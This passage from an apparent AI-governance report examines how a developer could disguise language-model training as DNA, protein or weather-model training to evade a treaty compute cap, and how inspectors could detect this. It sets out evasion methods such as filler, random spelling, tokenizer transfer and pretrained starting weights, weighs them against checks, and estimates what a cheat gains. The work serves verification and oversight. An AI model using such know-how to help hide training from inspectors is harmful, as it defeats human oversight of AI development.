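With seven nucleotides per character instead of four, the loss is already 1.46 bits, about the same as for human DNA. The next table compares the two disguises. Its last two columns come from dividing a 10^24 FLOP run by the number of nucleotides per subword token, assuming that the model does not group symbols internally and learns as well as it would from undisguised text.

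| Declared data | Average to match | Extra length with filler | Extra length with random spelling | Ordinary equivalent with filler | Ordinary equivalent with random spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA near the maximum | 1.9 bits | 18 times | 9.5 times | 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Bacteria | 1.72 bits | 6.3 times | 3.4 times | 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Human genome | 1.45 bits | 3.2 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

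The loss test is therefore much weaker for declared human DNA than for bacteria or yeast. Even with human DNA, the disguise leaves the developer with about a ninth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, although a model with internal grouping could recover some of the lost efficiency. Random spelling also leaves a trace, because a model can't narrow down a spelling until it has seen most of it. The predictable nucleotides would therefore tend to fall at the same places in every group of seven, though spellings of varying length would blur this pattern.

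Compression also raises the bits per symbol, to nearly 2 for fully compressed text, but models can't learn from fully compressed text. Lester and colleagues tested a learnable version that restarts the compression every 16 bits. It would take about 1.5 nucleotides per byte, so the loss they measured, 0.94 bits per byte, would be about 0.6 bits per nucleotide, still well below the figure for human DNA.

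### Checks on the raw sequence

Some checks need only the captured batches and no model. They are cheap enough to run on all the data.

**Symbol frequencies** reveal the plain code described at the start of this section. When unaccented English text is encoded this way, the first of every four nucleotides is always A or C, because the first bit of every byte is 0. Along one strand of a long real genome, A is about as common as T, and C about as common as G, but the code for "the" followed by a space has five As and only one T. This check misses any code that balances the letters, whether by design or through random spelling.

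Counting short sequences detects more encoded text. *Generative Language Models on Nucleotide Sequences of Human Genes* (2023) tried to predict each nucleotide in human genes from counts of groups of six to eight nucleotides, and the best perplexity was 3.83, or 1.94 bits per nucleotide. Such counts are therefore nearly useless for predicting genes, but they work far better on plainly encoded English, where counting groups of four in the right alignment is the same as counting letters and lowers the loss to 1.2 bits.

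The inspector can look for repeating patterns without knowing the alignment or the code beforehand. Text encoded with four nucleotides per byte has a pattern that repeats every four positions, whereas the protein-coding parts of genes have one that repeats every three, because three nucleotides specify one amino acid. Brixi and colleagues saw this three-nucleotide pattern in Evo 2's predictions, in which changes to the third nucleotide of each group tended to matter less. A strong period of four, five or seven would be hard to explain biologically, except in certain repeats. The check fails if the spellings vary in length, and a developer could imitate genes by choosing spellings of three, six or nine nucleotides.

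**Similarity search** against public databases is the hardest check to defeat because it tests where a sequence came from, not what it looks like. Standard programs find the closest known relatives of a DNA or protein sequence and estimate how likely a match that good would be by chance. Evo 2's training data, more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides from all the main branches of life, are public and would make a good reference collection. Encoded text should match nothing in it, even if the developer has made the letter frequencies and training loss resemble those of real sequences.

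Compression can measure how closely data matches a reference. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) gives the example of a human genome of about 3 gigabytes, which compresses to about 580 megabytes on its own but to 4 megabytes when the program can refer to another human genome. Encoded text would compress almost no better with such a reference.

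Many genuine sequences have no close match in public databases either. Researchers who sequence soil or seawater often find DNA from organisms that nobody has catalogued, and companies have private collections. The inspector needs laboratory records or a fresh sample to check these sequences. The search would miss text that the developer had planted in a public database beforehand, a risk Baker and colleagues raise.

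A developer could instead hide text as small changes to real genomes, which would still match the database. Little text would fit, as the example from Silva and colleagues shows. If a human genome differs from its reference by 4 megabytes, the text can't take up more than that without making the genome look abnormal. A training run of 9.3 trillion nucleotides would hold 3,100 such genomes and at most 12 gigabytes of text, or fewer than 3 billion subword tokens. Nearly all the training compute would also go to the surrounding DNA.

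### Checks on weather fields

The loss test does not work for weather models trained on squared error, because their loss is not measured in bits. The inspector has to test the fields themselves instead, one map at a time.

One test measures a map's *spatial spectrum*, which is the strength of the waves of each length that make up the map. In real temperature and pressure maps, most of the variation is in waves thousands of kilometres long, and shorter waves are much weaker. If a developer writes successive letters at neighbouring grid points, short waves will be about as strong as long ones. The test misses text that has been spread out or smoothed to imitate a weather map, although smoothing also destroys much of the text.

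Physical balances are harder to imitate because they connect different channels. One of them is the link between height and temperature that also constrains a model's stored constants. If *T* is the average temperature, in kelvin, of the air between two pressure levels, then

height difference = 29.3 × *T* × ln(lower pressure level / upper pressure level), in metres.

The lower level is the one nearer the ground, where pressure is higher. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, an average temperature of 270 kelvin gives a vertical distance of about 5,480 metres, and each additional degree adds 20 metres. The inspector can check this at every grid point, with a small allowance for humidity and for the gaps between levels. Away from the equator, large-scale winds also follow from differences in pressure. Text in the leading digits of any of these channels would break these relationships, but text in precipitation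 might not, because no such simple formula governs it.

Neither test detects text hidden in the last digits of real readings. The inspector can still remove such text by requiring the developer to round the data before training. Rounding temperatures to a tenth of a degree would do little harm to a genuine weather model, because the measurements are seldom more accurate than that. The hidden text would also be hard to learn. A change of 0.01 kelvin in a channel with a typical spread of 10 kelvin adds about a millionth to the rescaled squared error, so learning to predict it would barely lower the loss. A developer could get around this with code that enlarges the last digits, which is another reason to capture batches after all conversions.

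### An experiment with deceptive runs

The proof that re-encoding preserves information is solid, and so are most of the published losses for English and DNA. Nobody appears to have tested a training run designed to deceive. The 0.23-bit figure assumes that a model learns English encoded as single nucleotides nearly as well as English encoded as bytes. The overhead from filler and random spelling has been calculated rather than measured, and no one has established how often the checks would wrongly flag honest data.

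An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. One team would train small models with a four-nucleotide vocabulary, all the same size and with the same amount of compute. Some would train only on genuine DNA, with separate runs for bacteria, human chromosomes and unpublished samples from soil or seawater. Others would train on English in the plain code, on genuine DNA with 5 per cent English, or on English disguised with filler, random spelling or 16-bit compression. The team should also be free to invent other disguises and to use models that group symbols internally.

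A second team, not told which runs contained text, would receive the captured batches, checkpoints and training code. It would set its thresholds in advance on separate genuine DNA, so that at most, say, one genuine window in a thousand remained suspicious after the checks for repeats and database matches. It would then report which runs contained text and roughly how much.

The experiment must also measure what each model learned, since a disguise that prevents learning is harmless. The first team would test every model on new English text in the same encoding, subtract the bits due to filler or random spelling, and compare the remaining loss per byte with that of an ordinary subword model trained with the same amount of compute. It could also fit new input and output layers to each model and test whether the backbone had learned anything useful about language.

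Training a model with 300 million weights on 20 billion nucleotides takes about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly a day on one H100 chip at typical efficiency. A university laboratory could do dozens of such runs. Models this small would learn only basic English, so a few runs should be 10 to 100 times larger, to show whether the gap in loss persists as the models improve. A model would weaken the loss test most if its windows all scored like human DNA and it still had nearly the language ability of an undisguised model. By the arithmetic above, random spelling is the disguise most likely to produce such a model.

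## Scientific models built from language models

A developer could pass every check on the data and the loss and still end up with a language model if the weights had learned language before the declared run began. The captured batches would contain real proteins, and the losses would come from training on them. Only the small input and output layers would be new. Researchers routinely replace these layers for harmless reasons, such as making a model work better in Polish.

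### How researchers replace a vocabulary

Researchers call this *tokenizer transfer*. The backbone has learned to work with particular rows of numbers, so the main task is to give the new entries rows it can already use. An entry in both vocabularies keeps its old row, and researchers have several methods for the rest. Fast Vocabulary Transfer, which *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes, splits each new entry with the old tokenizer and averages the rows of the pieces. Another method, FOCUS, mixes the rows of a few old entries with similar meanings. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) reports that the developers of the Polish language model Bielik v3 chose FOCUS.

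*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) presents a method for adding an entry to a base model's vocabulary without training, using a donor model that already has the entry. For example, the donor might have an entry for "kitten" that the base model lacks.

1. Look for a few entries that both models have, such as "cat" and "young", and multiply their rows in the donor by numbers that make the sum come close to the donor's row for "kitten". Say the numbers are 0.8 and 0.3.
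2. Multiply the base model's own rows for "cat" and "young" by 0.8 and 0.3 and add them up. The sum is the base model's new row for "kitten".

In practice the sum has perhaps 8 to 64 terms. Only the multipliers pass from one model to the other, so the two models can have rows of different lengths.

A protein vocabulary would need even less work. Amino acids are written as capital letters, which a language model's vocabulary already contains. A developer could copy the embedding rows for the 20 letters needed, then train the model to treat L, for example, as leucine.

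Estimates vary on how much training a model needs after its tokenizer is replaced. In models that share one matrix between input and output, *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) trains only the new input rows and freezes everything else. It adjusts the rows until the attention layers respond to a piece of text much as they did under the old tokenizer. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* cites findings that the model needs extensive further training to keep its performance. The risk is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities during new training.

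### What a conversion costs and what survives

The byte-level model Bolmo provides measured figures. Its developers started from Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and kept the backbone. They replaced the subword layers with small parts that gather bytes into groups and take the groups apart again, and started these parts from random values. In the first stage they froze the backbone and trained the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens, with three goals:

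- The groups should end where the old tokenizer would have ended a token. The part that decides this soon reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.
- Each group should have the same effect on the backbone as the old embedding row, measured after the first four layers.
- The model should give each group the probability that the old model gave the token. If the old model gave "the" a probability of 0.2, the new probabilities for its letters and for the end of the group should multiply to 0.2.

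In the second stage they trained all the weights on another 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the number typically used to train a model from scratch. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the conversion took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval.

| Tests | Olmo 3 | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|
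| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Open questions | 72.4 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |

Performance fell most in mathematics. *Bolmo* attributes most of the remaining gap to the further training rather than the change of vocabulary. The backbone also stayed close to that of Olmo 3. When the developers added the weight changes from Olmo 3's instruction training to Bolmo's backbone, Bolmo's score on an instruction test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent without any additional training.

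A converted language model can have an output layer the same size as a DNA model's. The output layer of Bolmo, a converted language model, has 512 entries, as many as the vocabulary of the DNA model Evo 2. In Bolmo, 256 of them stand for plain bytes and the other 256 for bytes that end a group. An inspector would notice that Bolmo keeps the old subword table as an extra input, but its developers could generally do as well without the table by enlarging the new input part.

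Bolmo still takes text as input, so it is no evidence that language ability survives long training on proteins alone. To preserve that ability, a developer would probably have to keep the protein training short or mix in text, and the checks on the data stream might detect the text.

Some scientific adaptations of language models need no new weights. Cell2Sentence turns a cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its most active genes in order of activity, which any language model can read. A simple formula converts each gene's rank back into an approximate activity level. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) describes a version built on Pythia-410m, a small open language model, and trained on the 200 most active genes from each of more than 57 million human and mouse cells. *ChatCell* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also adapts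 a language model's vocabulary to cell data.

### Testing the first checkpoint

A run that really starts from scratch starts from random numbers, and random matrices have a property that an inspector can test. The *singular values* of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. If a matrix has *m* rows and *n* columns of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts nearly all its singular values between

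σ × |√m − √n| and σ × (√m + √n).

ESM-2's larger matrices measure 1,280 by 5,120. If their entries are drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice, their singular values should lie between 0.72 and 2.15. A singular value of 5 in the first checkpoint would mean that the matrix was not freshly drawn from that distribution.

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats violations of the law as very strong evidence of structure in the weights. According to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), trained matrices often have a long tail of large values. But most of a trained matrix can still look random. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that most of the values followed a slightly modified form of the law after training, and that a relatively small number of large values held what the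 network had learned. The inspector should therefore look at the largest values rather than the overall distribution.

A verification procedure in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) begins by checking that the initial weights appear random. This check catches a developer who submits a language model as the first checkpoint. However, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud object in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that such statistical checks are loose. An attacker can choose starting weights that pass them but are already close to the intended result.

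Their remedy is to fix the *seed*, the number from which a program generates all its random values. If the developer commits to the seed before training and cannot choose it freely, the inspector can regenerate every initial weight and compare it with the first checkpoint. If they all match, the initial weights contain nothing learned earlier. Choi and colleagues' full set of checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original run. They tested the checks on two language models and do not claim that the checks can withstand every attack.

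If nobody fixed the seed, the inspector can still test whether the finished model was trained from the initial weights that the developer submitted. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) introduces a test for this called SeedPrints. It relies on the finding that an untrained transformer is already biased towards certain outputs, that the seed affects which ones, and that a weak trace of this bias survives training. The inspector feeds the initial and finished models the same random vectors, picks the numbers in the last layer that tend to be largest in both, and measures whether these rise and fall together from one input to the next. The result is a *p-value*, the chance that two unrelated models would look at least this similar. Values below 0.01 count as a match.

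Each of four small models matched its own starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens, and none matched another's, even though all four were trained on the same data in the same order. Code Llama, which Meta trained on 500 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, still matched its parent, but only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.002. A failed match after a very long run is therefore weak evidence of fraud. All the models tested were language models with at most 7 billion weights. Because the test uses random vectors rather than words, an inspector could at least try it on a protein model.

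### Comparing the backbone with known models

If a finished model comes without a trustworthy first checkpoint, the inspector can compare its backbone with those of published language models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this comparison with an exact false-alarm rate.

It uses the fact that the numbering of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. A layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama model has 11,008 such units, and nothing but the random initial values decides which of them learns what. In two unrelated models, unit 17 of one has no more in common with unit 17 of the other than with any other unit. If one model descends from the other, the two units will usually still resemble each other. The test works like this:

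1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models, with one row per unit.
2. Calculate how similar each row of one matrix is to each row of the other.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how well the pairing preserves the numbering, with Spearman's rank correlation. For *h* units whose partners' numbers differ by *d*, this is 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (h × (h² − 1)).
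5. Convert the correlation into a p-value, and combine the p-values of all layers.

With five units, the pairing 1–1, 2–2, 3–3, 4–5, 5–4 has a sum of squared differences of 2 and a correlation of 0.9. The pairing 1–4, 2–1, 3–5, 4–3, 5–2 has a sum of 24 and a correlation of −0.2, as unrelated models might produce.

For unrelated models, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, often too small for a 64-bit number to represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from its ancestor. The test missed none of the 69 pairs, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Because related pairs have such small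 p-values, an inspector comparing a model with a thousand others can set the threshold at one in a billion and expect practically no false alarms.

The test does not flag two models as related just because they were trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on one dataset from different random starts, and the p-values were not significant at any of the four checkpoints they examined. Tests based on outputs do worse here. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports an output similarity of 0.48 for independent models trained on identical data, but only 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base.

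A developer can defeat the basic test by renumbering the units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a sturdier test, which uses two matrices found in each layer of many language models. The units in these matrices must be in matching order for the model to work. The test pairs the two models' units separately using each matrix, then checks whether the pairings agree, which renumbering doesn't affect. It has no proven false-alarm rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like proper p-values. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of the model's 32 layers of this kind with a wider one trained from scratch. It can also show which layers a model has taken from another, which matters if a protein model contains only part of a language backbone.

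Simpler comparisons are more likely to miss that two models are related. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared two methods on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had cut to less than half their size. A direct measure of weight similarity scored 0, as if the models were unrelated. Their own method, based on singular values that do not change when someone reorders or rescales the weights, scored about 0.9. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found that the direct measure failed after such cuts and weakened after some heavy fine-tuning.

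All these comparisons need the weights of the suspected ancestor. If a company secretly trained a language model and added protein layers to it, no public model would match. Tests that rely on outputs don't solve this problem. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports one that found 146 of 160 true descendants, with one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons, but it still needs access to the ancestor, and it compares models that write text. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) need the ancestor's training data instead. An authority could keep a confidential library of weights from the language models it has approved, since the draft treaty already allows the technical body to demand checkpoints, but an undeclared ancestor would be missing from that library too. Only a fixed seed covers this case, because the inspector then doesn't need to know what the model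 might have started from instead.

Zhu and colleagues also count a model as independent if it was trained from scratch to imitate another model's outputs. In a declared training run, those outputs would have to be in the training data, where the inspector can look for them.

### Models that mix text and science openly

Many developers say that their model combines text and scientific data. The authority then doesn't need to detect it, but still has to decide what counts as scientific.

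Meta trained Galactica, its language model for scientists, on 106 billion tokens, most of them from papers. Special markers enclosed protein sequences, and the tokenizer split the sequences into single letters. The model could both answer questions in English and continue protein sequences. Its vocabulary, data and output were those of a language model, although its subject was science.

C2S-Scale is a larger successor to Cell2Sentence, built on Google's open Gemma language models, with up to 27 billion weights. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes both generations as fairly competitive with specialised cell models such as scGPT, though they require resource-intensive training in several stages. Unlike Geneformer, which was not trained on text, C2S-Scale starts with what Gemma learned from text.

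ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is the opposite case. Besides amino acids and three-dimensional structure, it accepts keywords that describe what parts of a protein do. These keywords are English terms from curated databases, so a search of the training data would find many English words, but the model processes them as labels and receives no sentences. Its largest version has 98 billion weights and took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about where the draft treaty's ban begins.

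Later versions of Carbon-3B, the DNA model with an English vocabulary, will belong to a different group from the first if its developers add English text as planned, so an exemption for the first version should not automatically cover them.

### A language-model design without language

Chronos, a family of forecasting models from Amazon, shows why the authority should not judge by the name of the architecture. It turns a series of measurements, such as daily electricity demand, into tokens. As *Chronos* (2024) explains, the program divides each value by the average size of the values so far, then sorts the result into one of a fixed number of bins, and the bin's number is the token. For example, the series 20, 30, 40 has an average of 30, so its values become 0.67, 1 and 1.33 before being sorted. The vocabulary consists of the bins plus one entry for padding and one for the end of the series.

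Chronos is built on two language-model designs, T5 and GPT-2, and its developers changed only the vocabulary size, according to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026). The T5 versions have 20 million to 710 million weights and were trained on public and artificial time series (*Improving Significant Wave Height Prediction Using Chronos Models*, 2025). *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later version, Chronos-Bolt, which keeps the T5 backbone but reads blocks of numbers directly and predicts a range of likely values. Chronos-Bolt therefore doesn't need a vocabulary of bins.

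The configuration of such a model lists a language-model architecture, such as T5 or GPT-2, even though the training data contain no text. However, both architectures are also available with weights trained on English, and a developer could start from those weights, so the inspector has to test the first checkpoint here as well.

### Three possible rules

An authority could refuse the exemption to every training run that starts from a language model. The rule would have to apply only to weights already trained on text, because a rule against the architecture would also exclude Chronos and most protein models, including ESM-2. The rule's main advantage is that an inspector can check the starting weights exactly if the random seed is fixed.

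Science would lose less than one might expect from the list of affected models, because adapting an existing language model takes little computing. The 57 million cells used for the Pythia version contain 11.4 billion gene names. At three subword tokens per name, one pass through them takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP with Pythia-410m and 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP with a model of 27 billion weights. The draft treaty requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP, so neither run would need it, although training in several stages could push the larger model past that level. Galactica, which took more than 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval but would not have been banned.

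A limit on the share of text would be less strict. It would allow ESM3's keywords and the classification tags in Evo 2's data, and let developers add some scientific papers. But a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of text, and the American test for "primarily" biological data has the same problem. Five per cent of Evo 2's 9.3 trillion symbols would be 465 billion bytes of plain text, or about 106 billion subword tokens, as much as Galactica's entire dataset. The share also excludes any data used to train the weights before the run.

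A better limit would cap the computing used to train on text, for example at the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Under that cap, a model with Evo 2's 40 billion weights could train on about 42 billion symbols of text, or 0.45 per cent of Evo 2's training data. Evo 2's tags, at roughly 0.1 per cent of its bacterial data, would fall well below the cap. To enforce the limit, the inspector would still have to find any disguised text.

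The authority could also ignore a model's origins and data and judge only what it can do, which is closest to the purpose of a cap. A model that cannot write, reason or plan is harmless in the relevant sense even if it was trained on some papers. The European Commission's guidelines already use competence as one criterion. This rule would hinder science the least, but the authority could test a model only after much of its training was over. Choi and colleagues also point out that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from outside testers. A scientific interface makes this especially easy, since a model with 33 amino-acid tokens cannot answer a question in English, whatever its backbone has learned.

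The inspector could get around the interface by adapting Bolmo's first stage, which would mean freezing the backbone, adding new text layers, training only those layers, and measuring how well the model learns to predict English. The control would be a backbone of the same shape with random weights. For 7 billion weights and 10 billion tokens, this takes somewhat more than 10^20 FLOP, a small fraction of a run near the cap. Nobody appears to have tried it on a protein model. Bolmo's developers also had the original language model as a teacher, which the inspector would lack, so a poor result would not prove that the backbone contains no knowledge of language.

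For training runs above the ban's threshold, the strongest arrangement would combine a seed that the developer cannot choose, a limit on the computing spent on text, and a test with new text layers at several checkpoints. It would shut out large models that learn science and language together from the start, but would hardly affect small ones. 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with 3 billion weights, the size of Carbon-3B, on more than 500 billion tokens of English, but a model of Evo 2's size on less than a tenth of that.

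## A worked inspection of a declared protein model

In this invented case, a company declares that it will train a protein model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion amino-acid tokens, using the same 33-entry vocabulary as ESM-2. At six operations per weight per token, the run needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the company asks for an exemption.

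ESM3 comes close to this case. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes its largest version, which has 98 billion weights and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. For good scientific reasons, its developers did several things that would worry an inspector, so ESM3 is a useful example of how honest runs can fail a check.

### Whether the declared size is plausible

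The inspector can check the declared numbers before opening any file. EvolutionaryScale reports that ESM3's training data contained 771 billion unique tokens from 2.78 billion proteins. The declared 2 trillion tokens would be 2.6 passes through a collection of that size, which is unremarkable. If the declaring company claimed that all 2 trillion tokens were unique, the total would exceed the 1.4 trillion amino acids implied by Epoch AI's 2024 count of public databases, and the company would have to name the source of the rest.

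The number of weights is harder to judge. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained a protein model with 35 million weights in a single pass through a reduced dataset. Its perplexity was comparable to those of ESM-2, with 15 billion weights, and xTrimoPGLM, with 100 billion. On that evidence, a company that wants a model with 100 billion weights may intend to use it for something other than proteins.

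But perplexity is only one measure. Hayes et al. tested how well ESM3 predicts which amino acids touch in a folded protein, and its precision rose from 0.76 with 1.4 billion weights to 0.82 with 7 billion and 0.85 with 98 billion. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports no diminishing returns on a similar test up to 6 billion weights. The inspector should ask which task needs a model that large, but should not treat its size as a sign of cheating.

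### The checks in order

Suppose the company declares 80 layers with a width of 10,240. These dimensions give 12 × 80 × 10,240² ≈ 100.7 billion weights, and the embedding matrix adds 33 × 10,240 = 337,920. An embedding matrix for 100,000 English word pieces would add about a billion, far too many to be hidden by rounding.

The inspector then works through the checks below. A result in the last column doesn't yet count against the company.

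| Check | Pass | Fail | More access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | The chips did about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | They did far more, and the company can't explain it | Records cover only some of the chips |
| Tensor shapes | 33 rows, and a purpose for every tensor | A large table that no declared data reaches | Padding rows, or layers that group symbols |
| Vocabulary rows | Only declared symbols look trained | Dozens of undeclared symbols look trained | A few do, perhaps from stray file headers |
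| First checkpoint | The agreed seed reproduces every weight | The weights differ from the seed's | Nobody fixed a seed |
| Data trace | Sampled batches lead back to known proteins | A batch decodes to text or has no source file | Sequences without known relatives |
| Loss per document | Nearly all losses resemble those of known proteins | Many documents near 0.45 bits per letter, with no biological explanation | Low losses in a recognisable protein family |
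| New text layers on the backbone | Text is as hard to learn as with random weights | Text is much easier to learn | A small difference |

The last check is untested on protein models. It would take up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP with 10 billion tokens of text, or half a per cent of the run's compute, so the inspector might save it for cases that the other checks don't settle.

An inspector would need more access to trace ESM3's training data. Its developers trained a separate model to generate amino-acid sequences that should fold into known shapes. For proteins with a structure, ESM3's training used one of these generated sequences half the time, and no database contains them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer who uses synthetic data should hand over the program that produced it. The inspector could rerun the program, but would also have to audit it, because a developer could write one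 that hides text in its output.

The loss check could wrongly flag antibodies. ESM3's sources include a database of over a billion antibody sequences, and antibodies share long, nearly identical stretches that a model should predict very well. The inspector can clear these documents by matching them to known antibodies.

ESM3's training method would also make its logged losses harder to interpret. Its developers hid 30 per cent of the letters on average, but the share varied widely between proteins. Even encoded English is hard to predict when most of the letters are missing. The inspector should therefore score the captured batches again with the same share of letters hidden in each, say 15 per cent.

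When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector first ask for clarification, then take more random samples from the suspicious part of the run, and then ask for more people to be allowed to examine the data and code directly. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation. The draft treaty would grant a similar power, but ties it to worrying capabilities or behaviour in the model.

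### What a cheat could gain

Now suppose the company is lying and every token encodes English text. If each byte of text takes two amino-acid letters, the 2 trillion tokens hold 1 trillion bytes, or about 230 billion subword tokens. If only 10 per cent of the tokens encode text, the total is 23 billion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training a language model with 10^25 FLOP typically takes around 10 trillion tokens, which is 44 times the first figure and 440 times the second. Newer models have probably been trained on more.

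The declared dimensions are also poorly suited to learning language, because the run has only 10 bytes of English per weight, while Limisiewicz and colleagues found an optimum of about 60. With the same compute, someone cheating would do better with 41 billion weights and 4.9 trillion amino-acid tokens. That many tokens would require more than six passes through a collection the size of ESM3's, so an inspector should question an unusually high ratio of tokens to weights.

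The cheat would gain far more by grouping symbols inside the model. In the dummy-byte experiment by Limisiewicz and colleagues, text of twice the length needed only about 1.5 times as much computing, and the amino-acid code also doubles the length because it uses two symbols per byte. If the result holds for a run 10,000 times larger, the cheat would lose only a third of the computing. But the model would have to read about 12 trillion letters, so the declared count of 2 trillion would be false.

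Passing the loss check would reduce the gain. If the company added enough random letters to raise the average loss from 0.45 bits to 2.7 bits, the loss of ESM-2's largest version, the data would be about 2.4 times as long. The next table compares these options for a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the cheat does | Subword tokens of text | Ordinary language training with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
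| Puts text in 10% of the tokens | 23 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Uses only text, plus random letters | 95 billion | 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Uses only text, with the declared dimensions | 230 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Uses only text, with better dimensions | 560 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, better spent |
| Uses only text and groups symbols | 1.3 trillion | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |

For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. All the options in the table are below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, so the company could have applied to train the same language model openly. At this size, a false declaration would mainly help a company that expected a refusal or wanted to keep its language model secret. The incentive to make a false declaration would be stronger if the authority exempted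 runs of 10^25 FLOP or more.

### From results to a level of suspicion

An inspector who has a list of passes and failures still needs a way to combine them. A *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a result if the developer is cheating, divided by its chance if the developer is honest. The inspector multiplies the odds of cheating by this ratio:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio.

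A ratio below 1 lowers suspicion and a ratio above 1 raises it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that the statistician Good called the logarithm of this ratio the "weight of evidence".

The rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these checks. Suppose 1 per cent of developers who apply for an exemption are cheating, so the odds of cheating are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 98 per cent of honest developers pass the vocabulary check, as do 90 per cent of cheating developers, because a standard protein vocabulary is easy to copy. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.98 = 0.92, which lowers the probability of cheating only to 0.9 per cent. If a developer fails, the odds are multiplied by 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5, and the probability rises to about 5 per cent.

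The loss check separates honest developers from cheats better. If 95 per cent of honest developers and 10 per cent of cheats pass it, cheats are 0.11 times as likely as honest developers to pass and 18 times as likely to fail. Here is what would happen to 10,000 developers, 100 of them cheating, if the two checks were independent.

| Vocabulary check | Loss check | Honest developers | Cheats | Suspicion |
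|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 9,217 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Pass | Fail | 485 | 81 | 14% |
| Fail | Pass | 188 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Fail | Fail | 10 | 9 | 48% |

Six out of seven developers who pass the vocabulary check but fail the loss check are honest, so a failed loss check is a good reason to investigate but not to refuse the exemption outright.

In the third row, a developer who failed a check ends up less suspect than at the start. That is reasonable if the failure was a few unexplained rows, but it would not be if the inspector had found 100,000 English word pieces. Different kinds of failure therefore need different ratios.

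The starting figure matters too. If 10 per cent of applicants were cheating, suspicion after two passes would still be about 1 per cent.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checks are independent within each group. Passing one check must not make passing the other more likely, either among cheats or among honest developers. *Odds Law* (2026), which derives the formula for an answer that has passed a check, makes a similar assumption.

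With these two checks, it hardly matters whether cheats that pass one are more likely to pass the other. Only 10 of the 100 cheats can pass the loss check, so at most 10 can pass both, and suspicion can't rise above 0.11 per cent.

Dependence between checks matters much more when two strong checks share a weakness. Suppose the inspector adds a test of amino-acid frequencies with the same pass rates as the loss check. If the two tests were independent, about one of the nine remaining cheats would pass, and suspicion would fall to 0.01 per cent. But random spelling both raises the loss and evens out the frequencies. If all nine cheats did this well enough to pass both tests, suspicion would stay at 0.1 per cent. *Phantom Evidence* makes the general point that each additional correlated result adds less evidence.

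The vocabulary, loss and frequency checks share a worse weakness, which is that they all rely on the company's records. If the company submitted files from a genuine protein run in place of the model's own, those files would pass all three. The inspector would learn more from a check that fails for different reasons, such as rerunning part of the training or tracing proteins to a laboratory.

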